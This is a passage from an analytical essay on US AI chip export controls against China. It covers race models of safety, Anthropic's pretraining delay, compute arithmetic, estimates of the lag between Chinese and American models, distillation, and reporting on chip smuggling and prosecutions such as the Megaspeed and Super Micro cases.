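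Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning on those terms is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays out of the race only if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ / e

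The leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the formula to some invented numbers.

| Effect of the controls | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Double the lead | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| Double the lead and the enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Double only the enmity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

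In the model, controls that double the lead can remove the danger completely, which is a strong theoretical case for Amodei's buffer. If they also double the enmity, they do not reduce the danger at all. Nobody has measured either effect, so the model does not establish whether the controls help, but it does show that their effect on relations with China matters as much as their effect on Chinese AI.

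The runner-up in this formula is the nearest rival, whatever its nationality. For Anthropic, that is more likely to be OpenAI or Google than DeepSeek, and chip controls do not widen the gap between American companies. More competitors also make disaster more likely. If enmity is at its maximum and the teams' capabilities vary as widely as their possible safety levels, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) presents a model in which splitting the industry's resources among more companies shifts them toward speed.

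Amodei accepts that the American companies are racing one another and wants "a common legal framework" to restrain them. His buffer therefore depends on domestic law at least as much as on export controls. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected his proposals for both.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has since given some evidence of how a leading company behaves without such a law. On November 30, 2026, Amodei published a sequel to his September essay, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The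 company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If their lead over China is 6 to 12 months, a six-week delay equals 12% to 23% of it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model suggests the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff could keep improving their methods while they waited.

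The group expects more from a second measure. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. The group estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Under the group's model, that would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months.

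The delay is modest evidence that a leader will slow down to be cautious. Anthropic gave up several weeks voluntarily, with American competitors close behind. The estimate of two to three days excludes any progress the company made on alignment and security, which was the purpose of waiting. But this was one decision by a company that has built its reputation on safety, and it doesn't show that a longer lead over China would have produced a longer delay.

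Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time safety takes. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. If so, a company could slow down for the entire lead and still not be safe. Amodei hopes a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. That view is more convenient for a company that intends to keep building, but nobody knows enough about alignment to rule it out.

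A leading company also influences its rivals. Amodei hopes they will copy Anthropic's safety practices, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example also pushes them to race toward superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Mowshowitz still supports the three export control bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass, which shows that people can support chip controls while doubting that the companies they protect will use the time well.

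### Does the follower cut corners?

In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, a follower far enough behind gives up because it could win only by abandoning nearly all precautions. A shortage of chips could discourage a real company in the same way, since skipping a month of safety tests would save time but not supply 100,000 missing chips.

But people may not behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a simple race. In each round, a player chose Safe development and moved one step, or Unsafe development and moved a step and a half for a higher immediate payoff. Every Unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds,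 and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

Players chose Unsafe more often when they had fallen behind and less often when they were ahead, but their opponent's behavior mattered more than their position. In the main regressions, an opponent's Unsafe choice in one round nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next.

The results support the idea that leaders can afford caution, but suggest that some of the recklessness shifts to the follower. This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers had set out to test whether a higher risk of a setback would make players more careful, as they expected, and found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. They looked at race position only afterward, and its effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Being ahead was associated with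 more caution only among players who had just played Safe. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

Chinese practice fits the objection fairly well. Anthropic's *2028* cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological or nuclear risks. *2028* presents this as a reason to keep them behind. But these companies have been behind throughout, and some of the neglect may come from rushing to catch up with too few chips. It may equally come from weaker public pressure or different priorities, in which case more chips would not make the companies more careful.

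Even a large lead only delays the follower in building an equally dangerous system. By then the leader may have safety methods to share, or AI that can defend against a badly built rival system. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defenses. If the leader has neither, the same accident happens in another country a year or two later.

### Can the two countries still agree?

Supporters of the controls see no conflict between competing with China and talking to it. Beall (2025) told a House committee in June that America should out-compete China commercially and militarily, but be open to a narrow dialogue on superintelligence and perhaps a verified deal. Anthropic argues that such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. A country far ahead has more to offer and can pause development for a while without being overtaken.

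Chinese officials and commentators criticized Amodei's September essay, which asked for cooperation on safety and an end to chip sales, smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang said that Amodei was asking for China's help while trying to slow it down. Both had political reasons to say so, but the complaint has substance, because if both countries slow down equally while the United States is ahead, China agrees to stay behind.

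Some American critics think the harm comes from talk of a race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames the belief that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins everything. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. He also asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control AI powerful enough to create that lead.

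A race can also make agreement harder because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, it encourages secrecy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rivals who could agree to slow down. Each is tempted to break the agreement but is deterred because the other will notice and speed up too. The longer a company keeps new capabilities hidden, the bigger the lead it can build by cheating before its rival responds. In the earlier model by Armstrong and his colleagues, by contrast, more information usually increases the danger. Their teams make a single choice and have no agreement to protect, so they use what they know about each other only to decide how much safety to give up.

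The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach an international deal. The group would have the United States slowly resume research and look for ways to slow China down only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants to keep export controls in place while talks go on.

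There is one small sign that export controls and cooperation with China can coexist. In September 2026, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) applauds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. At the time, the United States already restricted chip sales to China but had not yet restricted rentals abroad. If the two governments use the hotline now that the November rule is in force, that will be better evidence.

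## Does less compute mean weaker AI?

The argument for denying China AI chips has the same four premises whether the goal is a military lead or time for caution:

1. Building frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, takes a very large amount of compute.
2. Chinese companies cannot get that much by evading the controls.
3. China cannot make enough chips of its own.
4. The resulting lead is worth what the controls cost.

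All four premises have to be true. The second is clearly doubtful if Nanos and colleagues are right that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. But the other three matter little unless the first is true. If a company could build a frontier model with two thousand chips, catching smugglers would make little difference, because no government can keep two thousand chips out of a country the size of China.

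### The arithmetic of a training run

xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs 396 trillion operations per second, so 100,000 of them would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 396 trillion) ≈ 12.6 million seconds ≈ 146 days

With a tenth of the chips, the run takes ten times as long. On H20s it takes nearly seven times as long.

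| Number of chips | On H100s | On H20s |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 146 days | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 27 years |

A company that began the four-year run in December 2022, two months after the first controls, would only now be finishing it, and its design would be older than GPT-4. A company could still finish in 146 days if it had about 670,000 H20s. It would probably need more in practice, because a larger cluster breaks down more often and has to move more data between chips.

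On these numbers, a chip shortage makes a large training run pointless well before making one impossible. But the numbers depend on the weak assumption that a company needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model as good as Grok 4.

### Experiments and users

Before the final training run, an AI company's researchers use its chips to test designs, data and training methods on smaller models, and keep what works. Suppose each experiment takes 1% of the compute of the final run, and the company gives half its chips to experiments. With 100,000 H100s it can finish about 125 experiments a year, and with 10,000 only 12, so a failed experiment uses up about three days at the larger company and a month at the smaller one.

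AI companies also need chips to serve customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving around a billion users, according to Epoch AI. A company with fewer chips has to cut back on one or the other.

Chinese developers describe this shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because it was trained with less compute. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models at the time, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could put a huge amount into its next generation. These remarks call for some caution, because a chip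 shortage is a flattering excuse for a weaker model. The V3.2 report is the most persuasive because it attributes a specific weakness to a single cause, and DeepSeek planned to fix that weakness with more compute.

The models have also become harder to serve. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At 8 bits each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and serving users would require additional memory.

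Moonshot doesn't have to supply all of those chips, though. Because it publishes the parameters, an American cloud company can download the model and run it for its own customers. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's advantage in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread this way. The controls therefore limit how many people a Chinese company can serve itself more than how many people use its models. They still leave the company without the chips for research, and the cloud company keeps the customers' payments unless the two have a deal.

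Compute may matter more for how much AI a country can run than for how good that AI is. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times China's compute, and that its research lead of a few months comes second. More chips let a country run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and put more AI workers into the economy or the armed forces. If this is right, China could have models almost as good as America's and still be able to run much less AI.

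### Each country's share

The newest national estimates come from Epoch AI, which uses customs records and figures on domestic chip production. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so trade data show fairly well where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the AI compute that companies have acquired since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip is a little over half as powerful as the world average.

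Two older Epoch AI estimates gave China different shares because one measured computing performance by location and the other counted chips by owner. When Epoch AI added up the performance of known clusters by location in May 2025, China had 15%. When it counted leading chips by owner at the end of 2025, Chinese companies had just over 5%. None of these methods counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as China's. If a Chinese company rents an H100 in Johor, the chip is counted under Malaysia by location and under the company that rents it out by owner. Chinese developers could therefore use more compute than any of the national figures suggest.

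World capacity had reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). If China has a tenth of that, it has about 1.7 million. A run the size of Grok 4's needs 100,000, which would be 6% of China's stock, so China as a whole clearly has enough chips for one.

It is less clear whether any single company can get that many together in one place. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took Colossus 2 one month would take Huawei's data center fourteen months.

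### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese AI models trailed American ones by an average of seven months through December 2025, with a minimum lag of four months and a maximum of 14. The lag is the time between an American model reaching a given level of ability and a Chinese model reaching the same level. Epoch AI estimates ability with an index that combines models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Every frontier model on that index since 2023 has come from the United States.

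The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, which it had chosen before seeing any results. It combined them with a method from school testing, in which the chance p that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

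p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

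Two months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) placed it level with GPT-5.2, from six months before.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026), gives a smaller figure for the newest Chinese leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten it. On December 3, 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score of 337 at the start of September. By December, the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

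### Why the measures disagree

The choice of tests makes the biggest difference to the estimated gap. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind, but it was only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker based on Artificial Analysis scores, puts it 2.2 months behind.

V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96% on three mathematics competitions, so those tests barely distinguished them. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* finds a similar pattern in other models. Across 17 benchmarks, it puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private ones but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions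 end up in its training text. The private figures are therefore probably closer to how the models handle unfamiliar work.

A model can also be much further behind at one kind of work than at another. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four in hacking. Kimi K3, released a month later, had the opposite profile. Axios wrote of frontier-level results, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models in hacking. Its overall hacking score was 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

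Researchers also have to turn scores into dates, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to do it. Suppose the best American score was 100 in January and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in October. The lag is three months if measured from the next American model above it and nine if measured from the next one below. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 110 in April, which gives a lag of six months. Raschka measures from the model above, so his estimates of the lag tend to be low.

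The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to paying customers on October 23, when it was 52 days behind by Raschka's method. The lag was 64 days when the company published the parameters on November 4, and 93 days by December 3. It will grow by a day every day until another open-weight model does better. Raschka also leaves out unreleased models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with theirs.

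Some comparisons measure the gap in scores rather than time, and a small difference in score can represent months of work. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap between the two countries "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January 2026 by an average of 8 points on an index where the leaders score over 150, and it estimated the lag at four months. Epoch AI also found that the frontier advanced by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months.

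Most 2026 estimates put Chinese models three to eight months behind American ones. The low end comes from public tests and the newest Chinese model. CAISI's tests are harder to game, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls.

### Training with fewer operations

Chinese models lag American ones by much less than the difference in compute would suggest. World compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. The United States has seven times as much compute as China. If American compute grew at the world rate, the United States had as much 20 months ago as China has today. Chinese models would therefore be 20 months behind if their ability depended only on the national stock of chips.

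Part of the explanation is that American compute is divided among different companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about as much compute as all of China. Another part is that companies have learned to get more from each computing operation.

DeepSeek's V3 is the famous example. It has 671 billion parameters in many separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. About 37 billion parameters therefore work on any one token, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

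6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's V3 is similar in quality to Meta's Llama 3.1, but Meta used nearly twelve times as many GPU hours to train its model, which uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million in rented chip time, a figure it said excluded earlier research and experiments.

The next table gives training compute and index scores from Epoch AI. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

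| Model | Version released | Training operations | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek V3 (update) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 137 |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

The updated V3 and Grok 3 came out within weeks of each other. xAI used about a hundred times as much compute, and Grok 3 scored two points higher, which is well within the margin of error. Four months after Grok 4, Kimi K2 Thinking came within about two points of it with less than 1% of the compute. These results are evidence against the view that whoever has the most chips wins. They also reflect xAI's poor use of its chips, since OpenAI beat Grok 4 with roughly an eighth of the compute.

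American developers have built efficient models too. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and does about as well on several benchmarks. Its developers did this by cleaning and selecting their training data.

Progress of this kind keeps lowering the compute needed for any fixed level of ability. V3's update scored higher than GPT-4 had two years before, with a sixth of the operations, so the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell at least 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continues, a company with 10,000 H100s, which today would need four years to match a run on 100,000, could get the same result in 146 days if it started two and a half years from now. A tenfold shortage of chips would then delay a particular ability by about two and a half years but not prevent it. This is a bigger problem for a policy of denying China that ability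 than for a policy of staying ahead.

The Chinese models of 2026 suggest that efficiency has not replaced compute. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. But Kimi K3 is among the largest open-weight models ever, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, improved through heavier training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) describes Moonshot's launch post, in which the company reported using substantially more compute for reinforcement learning. Companies that had found a way around the need for chips would presumably not use scarce ones for larger models and heavier training.

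So the first premise is true, but in a narrower form than its supporters often claim. Running many experiments and serving many users take a lot of compute. So does being the first to reach a new level of ability, though matching that level several months later takes much less.

### Learning from stronger models

Being second is cheaper partly because the second company can use distillation. On a hard mathematics problem, for example, its model learns from a stronger model's worked solution instead of finding one by trial and error, which can take hundreds of attempts. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the compute used to find that solution.

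American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at other tasks. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a developer that copied their models would have few good answers to learn from. That is plausible, but a low score can have other causes. For example, Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it.

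*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot denies K3's gains came from copying and credits its own changes to the model's architecture. 佘 adds that American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation before K3.1 Pro came out, and that the model improved anyway. This is good evidence against the claim that Chinese progress is nothing but distillation. It doesn't show how much distillation contributed, because Moonshot could have kept using any answers it might have collected from American models before the defenses were strengthened.

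Distillation weakens the case for relying on chip controls alone, since a developer with few chips can get some of the benefit of compute that an American company paid for. But it requires a stronger model to learn from. A developer that relies on copied answers struggles to overtake the company it copies, and it will fall further behind if that company keeps its best models private or gets better at spotting suspicious customers.

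### No China without controls

The effect of the controls can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. The next best test would be to compare the lag before and after October 2022, but Epoch's series starts in 2023. Comparing Chinese companies with one another doesn't help much, because the rules apply to all of them. Many also got chips anyway, by stockpiling, renting or smuggling, so the measured lag reflects leaky controls and is little help in predicting what strict ones would do.

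China and the United States also differ in more than chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, so they could not have bought as many chips even in an open market. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, notes that Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher pay and access to compute, so China's loss of talent is partly a result of the chip gap and partly a separate cause of weaker AI. Chinese developers also pursue different goals because of industry constraints and government policy, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A company's cheap models for factories may score poorly on a mathematics test even if the company has enough chips, money and talent.

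Amazon's example suggests that a developer can have plenty of chips and still lag behind the frontier. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips in the world, and no export rule limits what it can buy in the United States. Yet by Raschka's count, its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a single company that adds compute and changes little else. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3, and 佘 reports that the new model cut the gap between the best open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's main index from 12 points to 3. Moonshot had also reworked its training software, so the gain wasn't due to compute alone. Still, the result fits DeepSeek's account of V3.2, in which less compute meant a model with less knowledge. Both cases suggest that a Chinese developer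 with more chips would build a better model. Neither shows how large the effect would be across a whole country, and the comparison of V3 with Grok 3 shows that skill can outweigh a hundredfold difference in compute.

Better evidence may come in 2027. The November 2026 rule suddenly restricted large rentals abroad, so a slowdown in Chinese releases soon afterward would point to compute as the cause. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, may slip to 2027, and that Moonshot may go from a major release every six months to one every twelve or more, but it names no source at either company. Even if both delays happen, it will be hard to tell whether a shortage of chips caused them, because OpenAI and Anthropic have also recently tightened their limits on using their models' answers for training.

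## Smuggling and enforcement

The case for denying China AI chips also assumes that Chinese companies cannot get enough of them by evading the rules. Diversion, the delivery of a controlled chip to someone the rules exclude, usually begins with a legal sale. A company outside China buys servers, which then pass through intermediaries to a buyer inside China. Reselling them there does not break Chinese law, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. The United States therefore has to stop the chips on the way, often in countries where its investigators have no police powers. The estimates below exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that was generally legal until November 2026.

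### Estimates from known cases

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) thought smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China a year if they tried. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a much higher estimate for 2024, ranging from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. That would be about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

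The CNAS researchers ran a simulation many times, each time drawing random values for unknowns such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, within limits based partly on press reports. As a check, they searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s in total, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

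Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many chips were smuggled into China through 2025. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same combined computing power. It lowered this figure for allegations that may be false and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. It then multiplied the likely number of Chinese sellers by the likely sales of each and got 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

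The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling assumed to come to light. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for 10% to 80%. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. The second method borrows much of CNAS's model, so the two organizations' similar results are weaker confirmation than they appear.

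### Converting 1.5 gigawatts into chips

The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that sells a model of where every AI chip goes. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) used that model to claim that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had ended up in China. The figure excludes chips like the H20 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The firm repeated the claim in December, adding public trade statistics as support.

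The number of chips depends on how much power each one needs. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and one with eight Blackwell B200s about 14.3. Adding 10% for cooling gives roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2 per B200:

1,500,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 1.07 million H100s

1,500,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 750,000 Blackwell chips

A Blackwell chip performs up to 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the second figure equals about 1.9 million H100s. The claim therefore implies between 1.1 and 1.9 million H100 equivalents, depending on the mix of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives "up to 1.5 million" chips, which is probably too many because it allows only one kilowatt for each.

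Epoch AI's percentages imply that China's legal supply, including both imports and domestic production, was about 1.2 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. On SemiAnalysis's figure, smuggling would have brought in about 1 to 1.5 times as much compute as all legal sources combined. This comparison somewhat overstates smuggling's relative size because SemiAnalysis's count runs into late 2026, while the legal total leaves out what Chinese factories have produced since 2025. Legal imports have added little, however. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States allowed those sales.

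The trade statistics support part of the claim. China reports importing far more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending, but many of those servers are ordinary ones, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. The average price in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade was $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is typical of an AI server and many times the price of an ordinary one. The price also jumped in 2026. They estimate that this trade was worth about $11 billion or more that year. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would be 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips.

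That is a lot of chips, but less than a third of what 1.5 gigawatts requires. The rest of the claim relies on private data that outsiders cannot check. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of these chips, and the Southeast Asian figures might not include those re-exports. A CBS News investigation provides some support for this. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), CBS found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

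Smugglers have therefore likely brought several hundred thousand chips into China. A total above a million is possible and within Epoch AI's range, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald summarizes. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips. American officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China, but the company denies smuggling any.

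Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the missing chips in other warehouses, but has not given a number. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia's count of the chips Megaspeed bought through its hardware partners was also 50,000 too low.

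Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has since sent it only parts and replacements, with the Commerce Department's permission. Yet Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips into Malaysia in November 2025, according to trade records that Stanciuc cites. Both could be true if another company supplied the servers, but then Nvidia's ban did not keep its chips from reaching Megaspeed.

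The best evidence of chips inside China concerns companies with ties to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive (no relation to Jensen Huang). New York Times reporters read filings with China's central bank in which companies had pledged servers as collateral for loans, and compared the servers' serial numbers with the manufacturers' records. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries their story, reports nearly 400 servers at three companies connected to her and her family. Most had H100s or H200s, and 28 had Blackwell chips. At eight chips per server, that is about 3,200 chips. The filings are strong evidence that restricted chips reached China, but they do not establish that the chips came from Megaspeed.

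In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion to China, but on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, he replied, "It was not a lie", and said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) also reports that Huang explained the June 2025 ban by saying Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's inspectors look at some boxes.

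The ban came after the May statement, so Huang may not have suspected Megaspeed when he made it. But the statement was about diversion in general, and Singapore had already charged three men in a case involving $390 million of servers that the press linked to Nvidia chips. His defense about one customer doesn't explain the general claim. In his written testimony, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

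### Prosecutions

The largest case involves three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker. The Justice Department announced the charges in March 2026 in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors say the men conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors specifically claim in the indictment that only $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest they believe at least half of the total did. One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Super Micro told The Stack that the alleged conduct violated its policies.

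| Case | Amount | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case, 2025 | $390 million in servers | Three men charged; the head of the cloud company Aperia pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Plea deal |
| Super Micro, United States, 2026 | about $2.5 billion in servers | Sun pleaded guilty; co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty; the third man was a fugitive when charged |
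| California company owner, United States | over $300 million in servers | Arrested |

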